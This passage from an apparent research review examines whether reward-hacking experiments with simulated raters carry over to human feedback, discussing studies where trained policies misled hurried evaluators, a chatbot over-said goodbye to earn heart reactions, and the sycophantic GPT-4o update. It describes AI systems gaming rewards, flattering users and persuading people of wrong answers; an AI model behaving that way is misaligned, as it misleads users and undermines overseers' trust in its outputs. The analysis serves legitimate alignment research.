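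They then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with three changes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, used the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld most of the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

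That further run does not fit their claim that the missing text alone caused the fall in accuracy. Accuracy did not fall in that run even though the text was still missing, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, but a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to persuade rather than to answer correctly.

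Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain policies in the other two settings. In the code for the programming setting, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the policy's programs could not exceed 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not measure its effect.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article, so withholding the passage was a realistic way to imitate them. They also pointed out that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. An appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text describes the training as a standard pipeline, and few readers would have guessed that the passage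 was missing.

If the omission was deliberate, the question-answering experiment is a planted-bias experiment in which the reward model receives only part of the task. The human results are still informative, because the readers approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained, even though they had the passage. The results show that a policy rewarded for sounding right can mislead people who have three minutes to check its claims, but not that training has this effect when the policy and reward model receive the whole task.

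### Training on the labels of hurried people

Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked under time limits, but they gave their verdicts after training, so the verdicts did not affect the policy. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained a model on labels from people who were also rushed. They asked online workers to spend one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison between two answers. They trained Llama 3 70B to imitate the examples, then applied two rounds of DPO with 1,000 comparisons each. They used GPT-4o to judge the results.

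The policy improved quickly and then levelled off when the penalty for drifting from its starting point was weak, and improved slowly when the penalty was strong. The researchers suspect that the weaker penalty let the policy exploit errors in the comparisons. But the results most resembled their simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that a minute was enough to compare answers to everyday requests. DPO brought little or no improvement in simulations where a small language model supplied both the examples and the comparisons, so in this respect the small model was a poor substitute for hurried people.

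The workers had more trouble writing good answers. When asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, one worker described a forest missing from maps. Another worker later preferred the model's correct explanation. Ye and colleagues therefore also tried using the comparisons to replace bad examples with better ones written by the model, then retraining from scratch. This worked better than DPO.

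The experiment had no raters without a time limit, and the researchers did not count any feature the hurried raters might have favoured. It therefore tests how well training works despite induced errors in general, but cannot show whether a policy exploited a particular error.

In a direct human version of a planted-bias experiment, researchers would tell some raters to favour a harmless feature, such as a particular word. They would then train one policy on those raters' labels and another on labels from uninstructed raters. No well-known study appears to have done this, though one may exist. The case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is close, because the raters had a restricted view, but the researchers had not planned the restriction.

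### Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot

Companies can also test the effect of human feedback by changing how much it counts in training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can mark a reply with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 policy that differed only in the weight given to that prediction. The weights on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

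| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so a 28 per cent rise meant about 1.3 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The visible change was mostly a more cheerful tone, but the policy also learned to end conversations too early. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. When a user typed something unclear, the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

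The reward model had learned that users give hearts to friendly farewells, but not that farewells belong at the end of a conversation. Nobody planted this error, and the users were not wrong to like the farewells. The researchers varied only the weight on the heart signal and assigned users at random, so they could attribute the extra farewells to that signal with some confidence.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Raising the weight on hearts to 0.3 reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70 to 54 per cent, so helpfulness might have fallen even if rewarding hearts had encouraged nothing harmful. Han and colleagues generally found that the heart and helpfulness scores rose together, which makes the reduced share a more likely explanation. Adding a neutral third reward with the same weight would have tested this.

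### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update of spring 2025, which included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The ratings could therefore have both rewarded agreement and weakened a reward that discouraged it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

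User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. User approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because users who like being agreed with reward agreement in testing as well as in training.

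*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people that supplied its training labels, because good results show only that the model has learned to satisfy that group. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, but with their hired labellers only 38 to 46 per cent of the time.

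The users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o case may have contained an error, but nobody planted it, and OpenAI's accounts do not isolate its effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company did not publish sycophancy rates from before and after the update, or results from a version that left out only the new reward based on those ratings. To separate the causes, it could repeat the update's training once without that reward, and once with it but with the main reward restored to its earlier influence. If sycophancy disappeared only in the first version, the ratings would be the likely cause. If it disappeared in both, the weakened main reward would be at least partly responsible.

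## How closely simulated raters match people

Without an experiment that plants a bias in human raters, researchers can judge only indirectly how far the results of planted-bias experiments hold for real people (their external validity). They have compared simulated and real raters on the same outputs, trained policies on feedback from each, and replaced simulated users with real ones in tests of AI agents.

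### Similar preferences for length and lists

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models that are now old, and paid crowd-workers to compare pairs of answers as the simulated annotators did. People preferred the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and the simulated annotators 64 per cent. For answers with lists, the figures were 69 and 63 per cent. The simulated pool agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65 per cent of pairs, and another person agreed with that vote on 66 per cent.

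The simulated and human ratings weren't fully independent. The researchers had tuned their prompts to imitate people's stylistic preferences, and had told one simulated annotator to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. They had also kept only the 16 of 34 human applicants who agreed with them most often, and they later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Equal rates of agreement also don't mean the same errors, since a person and a simulated annotator can each disagree with the majority on a third of pairs, but on different ones.

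Some biases appeared only in the simulated annotators, which favoured the first answer shown and answers written by the same model.

The human labels that Hahm and colleagues collected also resembled those of their AI judge, but mainly because people and the judge agreed about which answers were better.

### Why the simulated annotators needed noise

Dubois and colleagues also trained policies on both human and simulated feedback. With human labels, policies that scored higher on the reward model won more comparisons up to a point, then won fewer. This is overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues also found with a gold judge. Win rates did not fall in this way when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels.

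The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as the pool did, but it was much more consistent. Any one of its labels differed from the majority of three others about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people. To imitate human inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues reversed a random 25 per cent of the pool's labels during training, which produced overoptimisation. They chose that rate because it was the lowest they tried that had this effect, so the simulation matched the human pattern partly because they had tuned it to do so. In further tests with best-of-n sampling, most of the effect came from the reversed labels and less from the variety of annotators.

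Random errors average out when labels are unlimited, but this reward model learned from only about 10,000 comparisons. It probably picked up accidental patterns from the noise, which the policies then exploited. A scripted rater that never contradicts itself doesn't produce this noise, so a planted-bias experiment that uses one may understate how easily training goes wrong.

The simulation predicted which training methods would do best with people, but not how well they would do. Across 11 systems, the simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.98, or 0.94 when only the systems the researchers had trained themselves were counted. However, the best penalty for drifting from the original model was ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones. People preferred the answers of the policy trained on human labels to those of an older OpenAI model 55 per cent of the time. They preferred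 the answers of the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels 43 per cent of the time, about the same as before training.

### Scripted and human teachers for robots

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected labels for clips of simulated robots from people and from a much simpler rater, a script that always chose the clip with the higher task reward, like B-Pref's perfect teacher. They fitted three kinds of reward model to each set of labels. One scored each step of a clip separately, one kept a memory of earlier steps, and the third, their own design, also learned which moments mattered most. The table shows the resulting policies' scores, where 100 means expert performance in the first two groups of tasks and a perfect success rate for the robot arm.

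| Tasks | Labels from | Separate steps | Memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | **50.0** |
| Maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | **49.4** |
| Walking and hopping | Script | 79.6 | **85.6** | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | **83.7** |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | **77.6** |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | **74.7** |

In the walking and hopping group, the best method depended on whether a script or people supplied the labels. That difference comes from one of the group's four datasets, where scores varied by 30 points or more between runs. Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer scores highest with both kinds of labels. The two simpler methods scored lower with human labels than with scripted ones in all three groups, so that result is firmer. A developer who tested those methods only with a script would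 have overestimated how well they work with human labels.

Kim and colleagues describe the disagreement between the script and people as "quite high" but give the rates only in a graph. In one example, the script gave a higher rating to an ant-like robot that was nearer its goal but had flipped onto its back, while the person preferred one that was still upright. The instructions told people to mark down robots that fell, so the person and the script were partly following different rules. The human raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and probably made fewer careless mistakes than hired labellers would. The script was the cruder rater in this case, but the final scores gave it an advantage because they measured the same task reward that it used.

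### Simulated customers are more agreeable

The larger comparisons from 2026 mostly cover simulated users who test AI agents, rather than raters whose feedback trains a policy. They are still informative because Williams and colleagues also used simulated users in their training experiments.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The table compares the people with one of the simulators, GPT-4o.

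| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to supply all the details at once and rarely complained. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent.

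Zhou and colleagues had people and models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55 per cent of the scale, and its overall performance by 18 per cent, but gave slightly lower ratings for task completion. The higher ratings would distort training only if the model overrated some answers more than others, which the study did not examine.

More capable models did not reliably imitate people better. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how models differed from people and asked it to behave more like a person, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

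Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at whether the mismatch depends on how hard the task is. They sorted 18 of the shop tasks into six levels, according to how many of five attempts an agent completed successfully with a simulated customer. The calibration error, which is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across the levels, was 15.1 percentage points for participants in the United States.

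Simulation understated the agent's success with people on some tasks and overstated it on others. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks with 60 per cent simulated success, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Overall success was 50 per cent in simulation, by design, and 45.2 per cent with people, so comparing only the averages would miss most of the mismatch.

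Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the tasks were sorted. An agent that can complete a task 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, and the task would then count as one with no success. This explains less of the gap on the moderate tasks.

The simulated customers also matched some groups of people more closely than others. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent, so a result from one simulator may not hold even for another.

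### A system that learns from edits

A smaller study by Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, is closer to training because the system it tested adapted to its users. The system summarised articles for a given audience. A user edited each summary, and the system used the edits to guide the next one.

When GPT-4o did the editing, two adaptive methods beat a non-adaptive system after one edit, then stopped improving. With human editors, one of the methods brought no significant improvement over ten summaries. The other did, but the people who used it had mostly just deleted sentences, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method. They conclude that the simulated editor's preferences were easier to learn because they were more extreme and more consistent than people's.

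The study is small. The researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged. The system also adapted through its prompt, without retraining. But the exclusions are a reminder that many real raters do the least the task allows, a behavior that simulated raters lack.

### Errors that simulators share

An experimenter who distrusts one simulated rater can use several and see whether they agree. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested this approach by having six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, then comparing the answers with real survey results.

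The models shared 58 per cent of the variance in their errors. Averaging their answers would remove the rest but not the shared part, and checking whether the models agree would not reveal it. Shared errors can affect training, as with Liu and colleagues' refusing policy, which fooled both its own judge and the gold judge.

About 65 per cent of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled when Zerhoudi compared one country with another. Errors common to a biased run and an unbiased one should cancel in the same way, but only if the simulated rater misjudges both policies equally. After training, the two policies write different answers, and the rater may misjudge one set more than the other. Zerhoudi did not test simulators that a system was being optimised against, and warns that such optimisation would add a further problem.

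### A proposal about mood and attention

Most scripted raters apply the same rule throughout, but people may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's mood, attention and self-control while working can shift what the rater rewards. They suggest, for example, that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional support. They have no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference labels, and the reports of strain they cite come mainly from content moderators.

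Their arithmetic shows why such a shift would matter if it exists. Let $f$ be the share of labels that people give in the altered state, and $\delta$ the resulting change in the probability of choosing the comforting answer. The overall probability moves from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of preferring the comforting answer by 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of 0.12. With a weak drift penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy would choose the comforting answer 92 per cent of the time.

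Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also shift together. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrative figures, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but not larger, and checks based on agreement between colleagues may miss the shift.

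If the proposal is right, a rater's preferences should drift over a working session and with the amount of distressing material the rater has recently seen. Preferences that stay stable, after accounting for changes in the prompts and instructions, would count against it. It would also be simple to script a rater whose planted bias switches on for a fifth of its labels.

### Whether a policy could exploit people's errors

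Planted-bias experiments support separate claims about whether a policy can exploit an error, which errors it exploits soonest and how much harm follows. The claim that exploitation is possible transfers best from simulated raters to people, because it requires only that people favour, on average, some feature the policy can produce.

Disagreement among raters weakens the average bias but does not necessarily remove it. If one rater in ten always chose the more flattering of two equally good answers and the others chose at random, raters would choose the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time, which is enough for strong optimisation to make flattery dominant. Disagreement protects the policy only if other raters err in the opposite direction.

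People can also notice a trick and change their minds, which a simulated rater following a fixed script cannot do. A paid annotator who reads hundreds of answers may tire of a stock phrase, but a user who sees only one has nothing to compare it with. Even if raters change their minds or are retrained, the reward model is unaffected until developers collect new labels.

The existing human evidence is consistent with the claim. Wen and colleagues' policies led more people to approve wrong answers, and Meta's chatbot, trained on users' heart reactions, learned to say goodbye too often. However, people did not judge the policy's latest outputs during training in either case.

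### Which errors a policy would find first

In simulations, a policy tends to learn to exploit a rater's error sooner if it already produces the rewarded feature often, if the feature accompanies good answers, and if the rater rewards it on many prompts. These conditions concern the policy and the training method more than the rater, so there is reason to expect them to matter with human feedback too. AlpacaFarm is mildly encouraging because its rankings of training methods under simulated feedback closely matched those under human feedback, but it did not compare errors.

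The order in which particular biases appear is less likely to carry over from simulated raters to people. Wang and colleagues gave every planted feature the same bonus, whereas people's biases differ in strength and depend on the topic. People may also react differently to features that an AI judge treats alike. Annotators who saw the word "empower" in every answer would easily spot it and might soon mark it down, but they would find it harder to notice a slight tendency to agree with the user. A model could then pick up the word early and later drop it, while its tendency to agree kept growing.

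The training step at which a policy starts exploiting a simulated rater's bias is not a usable estimate of when it would start exploiting a person's. Gröner and Chiou's system learned a simulated editor's preferences from one example but struggled to learn people's from ten. Inconsistent labels would probably delay exploitation of a human bias in the same way, though AlpacaFarm suggests that they also create new errors that a policy can exploit.

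### How large the effect would be

The size of the effect transfers least well from simulated raters to people, because optimisation magnifies small differences between raters. In AlpacaFarm, simulated annotators preferred answers with lists 63 per cent of the time, and people preferred them 69 per cent of the time. If this preference were entirely for the list itself, and answers with and without lists were equally common at the start, the ideal policy with $\beta = 0.25$ would favour lists by about 8 to 1 when trained on the simulated preferences and about 25 to 1 when trained on the human ones. The real preference must partly reflect better answers, so this calculation only illustrates how a six-point difference in the labels can triple the odds.

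People notice repetition, so a scripted rater can also make a bias spread further than human raters would. Suppose raters prefer a warm closing 60 per cent of the time when it is rare but only 40 per cent when every answer has one, with a steady decline in between. If developers collected fresh labels throughout training, the closing would stop spreading by the time half the answers had it. With a script that had a fixed 60 per cent preference, it would keep spreading towards all of them. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people tire of a repeated feature, so the correction for any given experiment is unknown.

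The same doubt applies to the loss of quality. Wang and colleagues used unbiased runs to isolate how much their planted errors reduced the quality of a small policy, but the result isn't an estimate of the loss from errors in human feedback.

### Weaknesses that scripts leave out

Real people are not always harder to exploit than scripted raters, because people have many weaknesses and a script has only the one its author gave it. A policy that can write freely may find human weaknesses that no researcher thought to plant.

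People can be persuaded, as Wen and colleagues' participants were, but a simulated rater's fixed bonus for self-praise stays the same however well the policy argues. Short-sightedness is also more complex in people. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, whereas *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes annotators who may neglect an answer's long-term consequences or cumulative effects. It proposes giving less weight to labels when the rater was probably not reasoning carefully. This correction would have to recognise careless judgements from the prompt and the answers, even as the policy produces new kinds of answers during training.

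A policy that can tell people apart can target those with a bias, as in the experiment where only 2 per cent of simulated users rewarded harm. If the policy has to treat everyone alike, differences between people dilute the bias instead. Real users reveal a good deal about themselves through dialect, spelling and choice of topic. A simulator that imitates some groups poorly could miss a weakness common in those groups.

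Scripted raters probably overstate how much people would keep rewarding a conspicuous habit, and understate how much reward a policy could gain by persuading people or telling them what they want to hear.

Researchers could test whether people turn against a planted feature after seeing it repeatedly, without training a policy on live human feedback. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard. For a planted-bias experiment, people could compare pairs of answers from the start, middle and end of a biased training run, with each pair differing only in the planted feature. Some would see a single pair and others a long series. If only those who saw the series turned against the feature, researchers could measure how much noticing it protects against the bias, and for which raters.
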